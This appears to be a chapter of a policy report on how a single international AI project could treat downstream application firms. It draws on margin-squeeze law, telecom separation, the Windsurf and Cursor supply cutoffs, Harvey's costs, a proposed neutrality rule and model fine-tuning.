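The European Commission can also punish a margin squeeze after it has happened, under competition law. Until the end of 2001, Deutsche Telekom charged competitors more to rent a telephone line than it charged its own customers for service over one. From 2002 its retail price was higher than the wholesale price, but the difference was too small to cover its own retailing costs. The Commission fined it €12.6 million in 2003. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld the decision even though the German regulator had approved the wholesale price, because the company could have raised its retail prices. The test was whether Deutsche Telekom's own retail business could have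 made a profit if it had paid what competitors paid.

In *TeliaSonera* (2011), a case about Swedish broadband, the Court of Justice went further and held that a margin squeeze can be unlawful even if the owner had no duty to supply the input and rivals could manage without it. The authority must still show that the squeeze is likely to harm competition, which is easier when the wholesale price exceeds the retail price. The conduct ended in 2003, but a Swedish court did not settle the fine until 2013.

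The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009). Four internet providers in California rented lines from AT&T and complained that its retail prices left them no margin. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them, since any duty came from the telephone regulator, and so antitrust law did not require it to leave them a profit. A low retail price would be unlawful only if it was below AT&T's own cost and AT&T was likely to recover its losses later. If the wholesale and retail prices were each lawful, the narrow margin between them was lawful too. In the example above, BT's retail price of £20 is higher than its total cost of £14, so the rival would lose in America but have a good case in Europe.

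An AI project with its own applications division could therefore squeeze other firms' margins with little fear of American antitrust law, even if its treaty required it to supply them. A project that sold only wholesale could not do this, but it could still charge too much, and margin-squeeze law would not help its customers.

### An arm's-length division or a ban on selling products

| Degree of separation | What the owner must do | Example | Remaining motive to favour its own products |
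|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Report the input's costs and revenues separately | BT before 2005 | Full |
| Functional separation | Run the input as a division with its own managers, bonuses and systems | Openreach from 2006 | Weaker among managers, unchanged for the group |
| Legal separation | Put the division in a subsidiary with its own board | Openreach from 2018 | The parent still profits from both businesses |
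| Full separation | Sell the input business, or stay out of products | Chorus, New Zealand | None, unless it has ties to a particular customer |

New Zealand's former telecoms monopoly split off its network in 2011 as an independent company, Chorus, so that the network business could take part in the government's fibre programme. Chorus may not sell to the public. A project barred from selling products, as in the Pre-Training Project, would be similar. An outsider could check fairly easily whether it was obeying the ban, whereas Ofcom had to set up a dedicated unit to monitor Openreach, a BT subsidiary.

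Defining a product would be the hard part. Even for telephone lines the boundary kept moving, and by June 2014 BT and Ofcom had changed the undertakings 24 times. The boundary between an AI model and a product would move faster. If the project taught its model to search the web and correct its own code, it might make some customers' products redundant without selling one itself. The ban would also prevent the project from learning what developers learn by running their own products, so it would need good reports from its customers about where the model fails.

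Full separation leaves the monopoly able to overcharge, so Chorus still needs a regulator to limit what it earns. Separation can even raise the final price if the buyer has market power too. Suppose a product costs $20 to supply and sells 100 − *p* units at price *p*. An integrated monopolist would charge $60. Two separate monopolists, one selling to the other, would each add a mark-up, and the customer would pay $80. With many competing resellers and no retailing costs, the price would return to $60, still three times the cost. A project that sold only wholesale should therefore supply many firms and have its price regulated.

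Regulating the price requires reliable accounts. In 2013 BT changed its accounting rules in a way that moved costs from a market Ofcom had just reviewed to one it was then reviewing. Ofcom also found errors and unsuitable rules that almost always assigned too much cost to regulated services. The project would have even more room to shift costs, since the same researchers and machines might serve API customers, safety research and governments.

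Slow service would be a problem too, because a seller with no rivals loses few customers by neglecting them. Ofcom planned minimum standards for repairs and installation, with fines for missing them. The project's customers would need similar standards for response times, outages and notice before a model is retired, and someone outside the project would have to enforce them. AI application firms have no such protection today, and they often buy their models from developers that sell competing products.

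## How Windsurf lost access to Claude

Windsurf sold a code editor with an AI agent that could write and correct software on a programmer's instructions. Customers could choose which developer's model the agent used, and Windsurf recommended Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had other suppliers, so a firm cut off by the project would probably lose more than Windsurf did.

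### Five days' notice

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, put Windsurf's revenue in April 2025 at a rate of $100 million a year. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was in talks to buy the company for about $3 billion, or about thirty times that revenue, and in early May the press reported that the two had agreed. Within a month, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off the company's direct access to Claude 3 models in five days.

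Windsurf responded in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which is now Cognition's because that start-up later bought Windsurf. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, so the dispute was apparently not about price. Other companies also ran Claude, but Windsurf could not buy enough capacity from them in time. It stopped offering Claude 3 to free and trial users unless they had their own Anthropic accounts. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage customers to switch.

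Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Ramzanali and Rajan point to Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, as another possible motive. But Kaplan named Cursor, which also competed with Claude Code, as the kind of lasting partner Anthropic wanted, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*. Anthropic also restored direct access for Windsurf's paying users on 16 July, two days after Cognition agreed to buy the company. The expected sale to OpenAI is therefore the best explanation, though the shortage may have made Anthropic more willing to drop a customer.

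It is unclear how many users Windsurf lost. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports that some frustrated users left for a competitor. A Windsurf executive said in TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) that usage had not fallen significantly, although users' most common request was to get Claude back. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) put annualised revenue at $82 million by the time of the sale. The fall from $100 million might reflect cancelled subscriptions, but the two figures may not count revenue in the same way. Jeff Wang, who took over as chief executive in July, said revenue from business customers was still doubling every quarter. If these accounts are right, Windsurf probably lost mostly individual subscribers, who can leave more easily than companies can.

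### Who got what in the break-up

The sale to OpenAI collapsed in July, largely over what access Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, would have to Windsurf's technology, according to Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that its exclusive right to negotiate had expired (Garfinkle, *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*, 2025). Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, his co-founder and several researchers in a deal worth $2.4 billion in pay and licence fees. It got a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology but no shares in the company.

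Three days later, Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, bought the rest of Windsurf for an undisclosed sum. It kept the remaining staff, but soon offered nine months' pay to anyone unwilling to work 80-hour weeks. Investors, who had put $243 million into Windsurf, did well from the Google deal, according to Reuters' *Cognition AI to buy Windsurf, doubling down on AI-driven coding* (2025).

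The product is still on sale, but Cognition renamed it Devin Desktop in June 2026 (Cognition, *Devin Desktop FAQ*). Cognition has grown to $492 million in annualised revenue and a valuation of more than $26 billion, and it still uses models from several developers, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026).

Windsurf therefore did not survive as an independent company, but it was trying to sell itself before Anthropic acted, and the sale failed mainly for another reason. It is more worrying that Anthropic in effect penalised a customer for its choice of buyer before the sale had closed. The project could do the same to a downstream firm whose prospective owner came from a country the project's members distrusted. Investors would presumably pay less for such a firm if they thought the project could veto their exit.

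### OpenAI, xAI and the ban on competing products

News broke on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI replied that comparing its models with a competitor's was standard in the industry and helped improve safety.

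In January 2026 Anthropic also blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor. xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its own model, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Ramzanali and Rajan object that Anthropic was now policing its customer's customers, but refusing to help a rival developer build its model seems easier to defend than refusing to serve an application company such as Windsurf.

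Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing models. They also forbid helping anyone else do so, which would give Anthropic grounds to act against Cursor for serving xAI. Anthropic's *K12 terms* for schools contain the same ban on competing products.

OpenAI and Google have narrower bans. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing AI models, though an OpenAI services agreement allows an exception. The Google terms that Brookings quotes forbid customers to use Google's services to develop competing models. Neither ban covers a company that builds a rival coding assistant on GPT or Gemini. Brookings is therefore wrong to say that all the major developers have an explicit policy allowing them to disconnect competing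 applications. However, none of these clauses obliges a developer to keep supplying a competing application.

Anthropic still sells Claude to Cursor and other makers of coding tools, despite its ban on competing products. It has either approved their products or chosen not to enforce the ban, and either way they depend on its goodwill. If the project adopted similar terms, the ban on competing models might do more damage than the ban on competing products. Smaller models would be the only lawful alternative to the project's, and training a small model on a better model's output is one of the cheapest ways to improve it.

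### When does it pay to serve rivals badly?

Customers notice immediately when a supplier cuts them off, but slower or less reliable service is harder to prove. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a provider that sells API access to application companies and competes with them through its own application. The quality of each application is

*Q* = *αq* + (1 − *α*)*e*

Here *q* is the quality of the model service the company receives, including speed, reliability and features. The company's own work on the product is *e*, and *α* is the weight that customers in effect give to the model service. Besanson suggests an *α* of 0.7 to 0.8 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing. If *α* is 0.75, a company needs to raise *e* by 0.3 to make up for a fall of 0.1 in *q*. It will probably reduce *e* instead, because it has less reason to invest in a product with fewer customers.

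The provider can worsen its rivals' service to win their customers for its own application. But some rivals will then close or move to another supplier, and the provider will lose their API fees. Besanson's Proposition 1 calculates how much better a service the provider will give itself:

gap = (1/*γ*) × [*αmu*(1 − *u*) + *αmus* − *pρη*/*q*]

The provider's application has a market share *u* and a profit margin *m*, and each rival has a share *s*. The API price is *p*, and *γ* measures how quickly costs rise as service improves. A rival enters the market with probability *ρ*, and *η* measures how strongly *ρ* responds to the quality of service, *q*, that rivals receive.

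The first term is the provider's gain from improving its own service, the second is its gain from worsening a rival's, and the third is the API revenue at risk. Besanson's explanation of the formula gives the second term as *αmu*², but the formula itself and the derivation in the appendix both give *αmus*.

The provider discriminates when the first two terms together exceed the third. Discrimination is therefore most attractive when applications earn high margins and customers care a lot about the model, and least attractive when API access is expensive or rivals can easily leave. The formula cannot explain a complete cut-off like Windsurf's, because the third term grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, so the provider would always offer some service.

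Besanson does not consider a provider with no application of its own, but the result follows from the appendix. The service that rivals receive satisfies *γq* = *pρη*/*q* − *αmus*. Without its own application, the provider's share *u* is zero, so the last term disappears and *q* = √(*pρη*/*γ*). The provider has no rival to harm, but it still improves its service only as far as the extra API revenue justifies the cost.

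The table compares the two kinds of provider. It uses Besanson's baseline values of *γ* = 1, *p* = 0.15 and *ρ* = 0.5, and assumes that *α* = 0.75 and *s* = 0.1. If the provider has its own application, that application holds half the market, which in this model implies a margin *m* of 2. The last column halves Besanson's baseline *η* of 0.5 as a guess at the effect of a monopoly, because much of that value comes from companies' ability to switch suppliers.

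| Quality of service to outside companies | Other suppliers exist (*η* = 0.5) | No other supplier (*η* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider has its own application | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Provider sells only the model | 0.19 | 0.14 |

A provider with its own application would give itself a quality of 0.38 in both columns. Keeping the provider out of applications helps outside companies, but in this example a monopoly that sells only the model still serves them slightly worse than a competing provider with its own application. That supports the case for minimum service standards, like those Ofcom planned for Openreach, even for a project barred from selling applications.

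Besanson also applies the model to existing companies but calls the results illustrative, not estimates. The reported gap is 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. Besanson includes a warning about Anthropic's coding business but gives no figure, knowing of no public evidence that it favoured its own product. The published inputs do not produce the reported gaps. For Google, *α* is 0.80, *m* is 0.40 and *γ* is 1. Because *u*(1 − *u*) is never more than 0.25, neither Google's service to itself nor the gap could exceed 0.08. The model is useful for showing which conditions encourage discrimination, but not for measuring how much of it occurs.

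### The Vanderbilt neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan's report, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in January 2026, proposes a draft law against such discrimination. Its general rule would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new versions. The rule would also apply to the provider's own applications. Providers could still charge more for faster or better service if anyone could buy it on the same terms. This is less strict than the equivalence of inputs that BT promised, because the provider would not have to use the same systems for everyone.

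The draft also bans several specific practices. A provider could not:

- make customers buy an unrelated product along with the model
- favour its own applications, or companies it has ties with, when computing power is scarce
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- use confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with it

Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and their policies on the quality of service, including who gets priority.

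The exceptions cover companies that foreign adversaries control, companies on government sanctions or security lists, and compliance with other laws. Another exception concerns fraud, crime and security incidents, but its wording is faulty. It states that the law does not *require* providers to protect against them, when the intended word was presumably *prevent*.

The statute does not specify who would enforce the rule, which could be the Federal Trade Commission, the FCC, state attorneys general or injured companies. Besanson suggests testing compliance by sending identical requests through the provider's own application and its public API and comparing the results. If the project had no applications of its own, an auditor would have to compare results between customers.

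Such rules have made little progress. Brookings expects no action from Congress in the current political climate. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how large platforms treat the businesses that use them. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) notes that the European Commission has decided not to extend the act to generative AI.

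### Would the rule have protected Windsurf?

Ramzanali and Rajan say that under their rule Anthropic could not have curtailed Windsurf's access. This is less certain than they suggest, because the draft does not define "similarly situated". Windsurf would have compared itself with Cursor, which sold a similar product and kept its access. Anthropic would have replied that Cursor was not about to become part of OpenAI. The draft says the rule protects companies with ties to the provider, but does not mention companies with ties to a competing provider.

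Windsurf would have had a better answer to Anthropic's claim that computing power was scarce. Anthropic could not have cited the shortage to cut off Windsurf while keeping Claude Code running at full capacity. It would have had to spread the shortage across both products or find another justification for cutting off Windsurf.

The rule might also have applied to the xAI case, because it covers indirect discrimination. But a court might well decide that a company using Claude to develop a competing model is not in the same position as an ordinary programmer. OpenAI would probably lose for the same reason.

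A more important weakness for the project is that the draft doesn't require providers to give notice before withdrawing access for a permitted reason. Even if Windsurf had known that Anthropic could lawfully stop supplying it, a few months' warning would have let it buy capacity elsewhere and test replacement models before the change affected its customers.

### Do developers already have enough protection?

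Some economists and investors think competition makes such a rule unnecessary. If one developer refuses to sell, an application company can buy from another. Brookings accepts that this may be true for now, since the leading models perform about equally well at coding and cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights are also available. Wang even sees an advantage in not training a model, because Windsurf can switch to whichever is best value, while the developers' applications are largely tied to their own models.

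Windsurf's experience supports this argument up to a point. It stayed in business without direct access for six weeks, partly by promoting Gemini. But customers still wanted Claude, and a firm with less money might not have lasted as long. Ramzanali and Rajan add that even a temporary lead can matter, because companies may permanently lose customers in the months before another developer catches up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of business spending on models in 2025, and all three sell coding applications, so the other two might also have reasons to refuse a company that one has excluded.

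The case for relying on competition disappears once the law allows only one developer of frontier models. Windsurf had four ways to limit the damage, and the project could close all of them:

| What helped Windsurf | What would happen under the project |
|---|---|
| Gemini and other rival models | Only older or smaller models would remain |
| Other companies that hosted Claude | They would exist only if the project let them host its models |
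| Customers' own accounts with Anthropic | The project could forbid customers to use their accounts through an excluded firm |
| A new owner that Anthropic would accept | This would help only if the old owner had been the problem |

A neutrality rule would therefore be much more valuable under the project than it is today, but the Vanderbilt draft would need changes. Its exception for companies on government security lists assumes that the provider and the government are separate. The governments that owned the project would also write the lists, so they could exclude a company by adding its name. The treaty would need to let the company challenge the decision before losing access, and let the company, or at least an independent reviewer with security clearance, see the reasons. In an emergency the project could suspend service first, provided the review followed within days.

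## Cursor's margins, its own models and its sale to SpaceX

Cursor, the coding assistant that kept its access to Claude when Windsurf lost it, is probably the largest business yet built mainly on models that other companies trained. It had billions of dollars in revenue and a choice of suppliers. Even so, for a time it spent more serving its customers than they paid, and in August 2026 it sold itself to SpaceX, which had its own models.

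### Growth while a supplier competed

Estimates of Cursor's revenue come mainly from the research firm Sacra (Asplund, *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*) and the news site The Information. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Date | Cursor's annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million | Asplund |
| April 2025 | $200 million | Asplund |
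| November 2025 | $1 billion | The Information |
| December 2025 | $1.2 billion | Asplund |
| March 2026 | $2.7 billion | The Information |
| Mid-2026 | $4 billion | Asplund |

Anthropic supplied Cursor with Claude and in February 2025 launched a competing product, Claude Code. By Asplund's estimates, Claude Code overtook Cursor in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by February 2026. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had reached $1 billion a month earlier. Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

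Cursor's revenue still more than doubled between December and March, so its suppliers' competing products did not stop it from growing, though they probably limited what it could charge. OpenAI and Anthropic also mostly kept their model prices steady instead of cutting them, which hurt Cursor and other buyers, according to Palazzolo in *The Power of Defaults*. The investor Tomasz Tunguz also thought that relying on suppliers with competing products squeezed Cursor's margins.

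Cursor seems to have relied on Anthropic far more than on its other suppliers. It told *The Pulse*, a software newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, that its users rarely chose Google's Gemini, and it later said that OpenAI accounted for about 5% of its traffic. Most of the rest was presumably Claude and Cursor's own models.

### What a margin of minus 23% includes

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product, which for Cursor is largely the cost of running models. The Information reported that Cursor's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning it spent $123 on serving customers for every $100 of revenue. At revenue of $1.2 billion a year, that is a shortfall of about $70 million a quarter before salaries or research.

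The margin depends on how a company classifies its costs. Some AI start-ups record part of their spending on models as marketing, and The Information gives Cursor as an example. That part is probably the cost of serving people on free plans. They bring in no revenue, but some of them later pay, so a company can argue that serving them is a form of advertising.

Suppose a company has $100 million in revenue and spends $90 million on models for paying customers and $33 million on models for free users. Its gross margin is minus 23% if it counts both costs and plus 10% if it books free use as marketing, but it loses the same amount either way. If Cursor's minus 23% already left out some free use, its margin with all use counted was even lower.

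The Information also reported that Cursor's gross margin had recently turned positive by late April 2026. Asplund, writing after SpaceX agreed in June to buy the company, still gives about minus 20%, but this may be an older figure. Part of the improvement could also come from a change in classification, so the positive margin is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Composer and its Chinese base

Cursor's main response was to develop its own models, called Composer. It built them on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which releases its weights for anyone to download. *Cursor, Kimi, and the Open Source Bet*, a summary of an article by Tunguz, attributes the choice to Chinese open-weight models being newer. The best American ones were about eight months old on average, and the Chinese ones about seven weeks old.

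According to the same summary, Cursor's model is close in quality to the best available, at about an eighth of the price. Cursor's own data suggest a smaller advantage. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Composer cost about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for each line of code that users accepted. Cost per accepted line is a better measure than price per request, because users accept more of what the expensive models write.

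A fivefold saving from Composer could account for the whole improvement in Cursor's margin by April, though the reports do not say how much work Cursor had moved to it. If all $123 of Cursor's costs went on frontier models, and Composer cost Cursor itself a fifth as much for the same work, moving a share *x* of the work to Composer would reduce the cost to 123 × (1 − 0.8*x*). Cursor would then break even with a little under a quarter of its work on Composer, and reach a gross margin of 50% with about three-quarters.

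### Why Cursor sold

In April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, obtained the right to buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion. It could instead pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026).

Cursor was not desperate to sell. Au-Yeung (2025) reported in *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup. Can It Last?* that its valuation had risen from $2.5 billion to $29.3 billion during 2025, although it was losing money. Fortune (2026) reported that it had also been in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. But some investors told the magazine that Cursor's natural course was to go public, and that it would first have to fix the economics of serving each customer. A month before the SpaceX deal, Garfinkle (2026) warned in *Cursor's crossroads* that competition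 from Anthropic and OpenAI could halt its growth.

SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, and more than 700,000 AI chips were coming online in its data centres. But by Tunguz's figures, weekly use of xAI's models had fallen 90% from its peak. Cursor had millions of users, and its records of which code they accepted or changed would help SpaceX train a better coding model.

SpaceX agreed in June to pay the full price in its own shares, which had begun trading days earlier (Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). The price was about fifteen times Cursor's annualised revenue, compared with about thirty times for Windsurf in its failed sale to OpenAI.

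The sale closed on 14 August. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's chips would let it build "stronger models that are also more economical to run" and charge customers less. This supports the view that Cursor sold largely to escape its model bills, although the $60 billion price could also explain the sale. Its investors did well and the product continued, but Cursor ceased to be an independent company. 李 (2026), in *OpenAI 与 SpaceX 达成协议，将 AI 模型接入 Grok Build*, reports that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models, on 30 November.

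### OpenAI's notice and its reversal

Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, it broke a contract with OpenAI. Musk also admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

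OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, whereas Windsurf had five days. But the contract apparently capped the notice, and a firm that depends on one supplier needs a guaranteed minimum. European law would not have helped much. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's Data Act gives customers rights when they leave a cloud provider, but not when the provider cuts them off.

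Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, was more conciliatory, saying that Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years (Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*) and that the companies were still talking. He also said that OpenAI's models accounted for roughly 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to the newsletter The State of AI.

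That 5% may understate Cursor's reliance on OpenAI. *YouTube Summaries* includes a video commentator's objection that OpenAI's models use fewer tokens for the same work. On Cursor's own test, Anthropic's Fable used about 103,000 tokens per task and OpenAI's Sol about 28,000. If Cursor measured traffic in tokens, and every other model used as many as Fable, OpenAI's 5% of tokens would be about 16% of tasks. A second comparison, of 36,000 tokens with 17,000, gives 10%. Losing that much would have inconvenienced Cursor without threatening its business. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly.

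Within hours, Anthropic said it planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor, Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. In January Anthropic had blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor, and Cursor and xAI now had the same owner. But Anthropic was by then renting computing power from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month by Asplund's figures. The State of AI observes that if Anthropic had cut off Cursor, it would have been enforcing its terms against the company it rented from. The sale therefore gave Cursor a form of protection that Windsurf never had, because Anthropic, its main supplier, needed Cursor's new owner.

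OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. The market researcher IDC (2026) argued that removing OpenAI's models from Cursor would make Codex more attractive, which helped explain why OpenAI would give up the revenue. Later events fit OpenAI's stated reason better. On 12 November, it extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement.

OpenAI wrote on X that the agreement "keeps OpenAI models available in Grok Build (formerly Cursor)" and would give more developers and businesses access to Astra. Minutes earlier, SpaceX had announced that the editor now offered the whole GPT-6 family. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal strengthens protections on SpaceX's use of the models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan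 To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) also describes the agreement as a reversal of the August plan.

OpenAI would have had little reason to return to Cursor with its newest model if it had mainly wanted to promote Codex. But competition probably helped bring it back. Cursor could still offer Claude and Grok, so OpenAI would have lost sales by staying away while doing Cursor little harm. The project, as a monopoly, would face no such pressure to settle a dispute with a customer.

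### Harvey's bill for a popular product

Harvey sells AI tools to law firms and companies' legal departments. As customers used its product more, its gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 September, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). Harvey declined to comment on its finances but said its token use had risen twentyfold during the year. Use had jumped after it updated its AI agents in March.

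The fall in margin means that direct costs tripled relative to revenue, from 50 cents on the dollar to $1.50. Harvey evidently could not or did not charge customers for most of the extra use. It had annualised revenue of $350 million by August (Dina (2026), in *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation*). At that level, a gross margin of minus 50% would mean losing $175 million a year before paying engineers or sales staff.

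In August Harvey released Tenet, a legal model built on Moonshot's Kimi K3. It had previously relied on models from OpenAI, which was also an investor in Harvey, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Harvey's gross margin became positive again after it launched Tenet and made other changes to how it used AI. The people who spoke to Bloomberg did not separate the effects of these changes, so the others may have mattered as much as Tenet.

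Tenet was cheap to make because Moonshot had already paid for the expensive first stage of training. Harvey said the work took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips, according to IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). That is about 220,000 chip-hours, or roughly $1.1 million at an assumed rent of $5 an hour, not counting staff and data. Harvey also said Tenet beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Anthropic, however, told investors that Harvey still needed Opus for its hardest work. Both companies had a commercial interest in what they said, but their claims are compatible because a model can do better on average and still fail on the hardest cases.

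In 2025 Harvey dropped an earlier legal model after general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all beat it on Harvey's own test, according to Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR*. Tenet could be overtaken too unless Harvey keeps rebuilding it on newer weights. Matt Kraning, a partner at Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, thinks a company's own model often gives it only the appearance of independence (Darth Sahara (2026), in *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ*). He has a point about Harvey, which has replaced some of its dependence on American developers with dependence on Moonshot's next release.

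### Has anyone made money on bought models?

Documented net profits on bought models are harder to find than documented losses. This may be partly because private companies rarely publish their accounts, and a margin of minus 50% is more newsworthy than one of plus 50%.

The best positive evidence is Harvey before March 2026, when it had a gross margin of about 50% while buying its models. This shows that the business can work when customers pay well and use is moderate. It does not show that Harvey made a profit, because Harvey still had to pay its other costs out of that margin. Cursor's figures show that rapid growth like Cognition's is not evidence of profit either.

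Paul Monasterio, whose company Kalepa sells AI to insurers, argues in *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (2026) that application firms can last if they have something a model developer cannot copy, such as physical assets, network effects, customers' trust or specialised data. He expects firms without such an advantage to fail, including some that are counting on cheaper models to make them profitable, because cheaper models also make it easier for a developer to offer the same product. Monasterio has an interest in this view, and he gives no figures for his own company. But his point about costs would also apply if the project cut its wholesale price, because every application firm would benefit equally and competition would pass much of the saving to customers.

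Other application firms are buying less from outside model developers. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, handles 80% of queries with its own models. Abridge is building a clinical model on weights that Nvidia released, and Ramp, a financial software company, is considering training a model for the first time.

### What a monopoly would leave

Rival suppliers and open-weight models helped both Cursor and Harvey, and Cursor also had a rich buyer. Under the project, no other frontier developer could step in as Anthropic did.

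Companies could keep adapting the copies of Kimi K3's open weights that they have already downloaded, because nobody could recall them. But if China joined the treaty, Moonshot would need approval to train a successor above the computing threshold. If China stayed out and trained one anyway, Forethought's draft would cut the country out of AI-related trade, so firms in member states might not be allowed to use the model. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* estimated that Chinese models were already six to twelve months behind the best American ones. Without new open weights near the frontier, that gap would keep widening for as long as the project improved its own models.

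Even old weights would help hold down prices. The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) that open models can set the price without winning market share. Another issue of The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Pinterest now spends $8 on open models for work that used to cost it $100 on a closed one. AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% with a 2% fall in quality.

The most a buyer will pay for the frontier model is *c + d*, where *c* is the cost of doing the task with an open model and *d* is how much more the frontier model's result is worth to the buyer. If *c* is $8 and the better result is worth $40 more, the project can charge up to $48. As the open model falls further behind, *d* rises and so does the price the project can charge. Open models would therefore limit the price of summaries and routine correspondence for much longer than the price of autonomous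 programming.

A firm can protect itself by using the frontier model only where it has to. The table continues the example of a company that spends $123 on frontier models for every $100 of revenue, and again assumes that the company's own model does the same work for a fifth of the cost.

| Share of work on the firm's own model | Gross margin at the original frontier price | Gross margin if the frontier price doubles |
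|---|---|---|
| None | −23% | −146% |
| 25% | 2% | −91% |
| 50% | 26% | −35% |
| 80% | 56% | 31% |

A company that could move 80% of its work off the project's model, the share Decagon reports, would keep a positive margin even if the project doubled its price. A company that had only just broken even by moving a quarter of its work would be ruined unless it could raise its own prices. Its competitors would face the same increase, so it could probably pass some of the cost on to customers, but they might use less.

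A rich buyer would be much harder to find. SpaceX wanted Cursor partly to train and distribute its own frontier models, and the treaty would forbid that training. Another wealthy company might buy an application firm for its customers and cover its losses for a while, but it could not supply the firm with a cheaper frontier model. A buyer that supplied something the project needed, such as data centres, might have some influence over the project, much as SpaceX's ownership seems to have protected Cursor's access to Claude. However, most application firms would not have an owner like that.

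A regular supply of newer weights might therefore be the most useful treaty term for these firms. Hadshar and Davidson's rule on selling the weights of weaker models would provide this if it covered application companies. Composer and Tenet both began with weights that somebody else had trained and released, and their successors would need newer weights to start from every year or so.

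## Fine-tuning a model that someone else holds

Cursor and Harvey could build their own models because Moonshot had released its weights. A project that kept its weights secret could still let customers fine-tune its models on its own machines. Several developers sell this service today, though OpenAI is closing its version.

### Examples, graders and adapters

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a file of requests paired with good answers, such as customers' emails and the replies that experienced staff wrote. Training then adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In mathematical terms, it reduces

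*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the request, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the answer, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token given the request and the earlier tokens. The customer holds back some examples from training and uses them to compare the tuned model with the original. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. If 50 have no effect, OpenAI advises rethinking the task before adding more.

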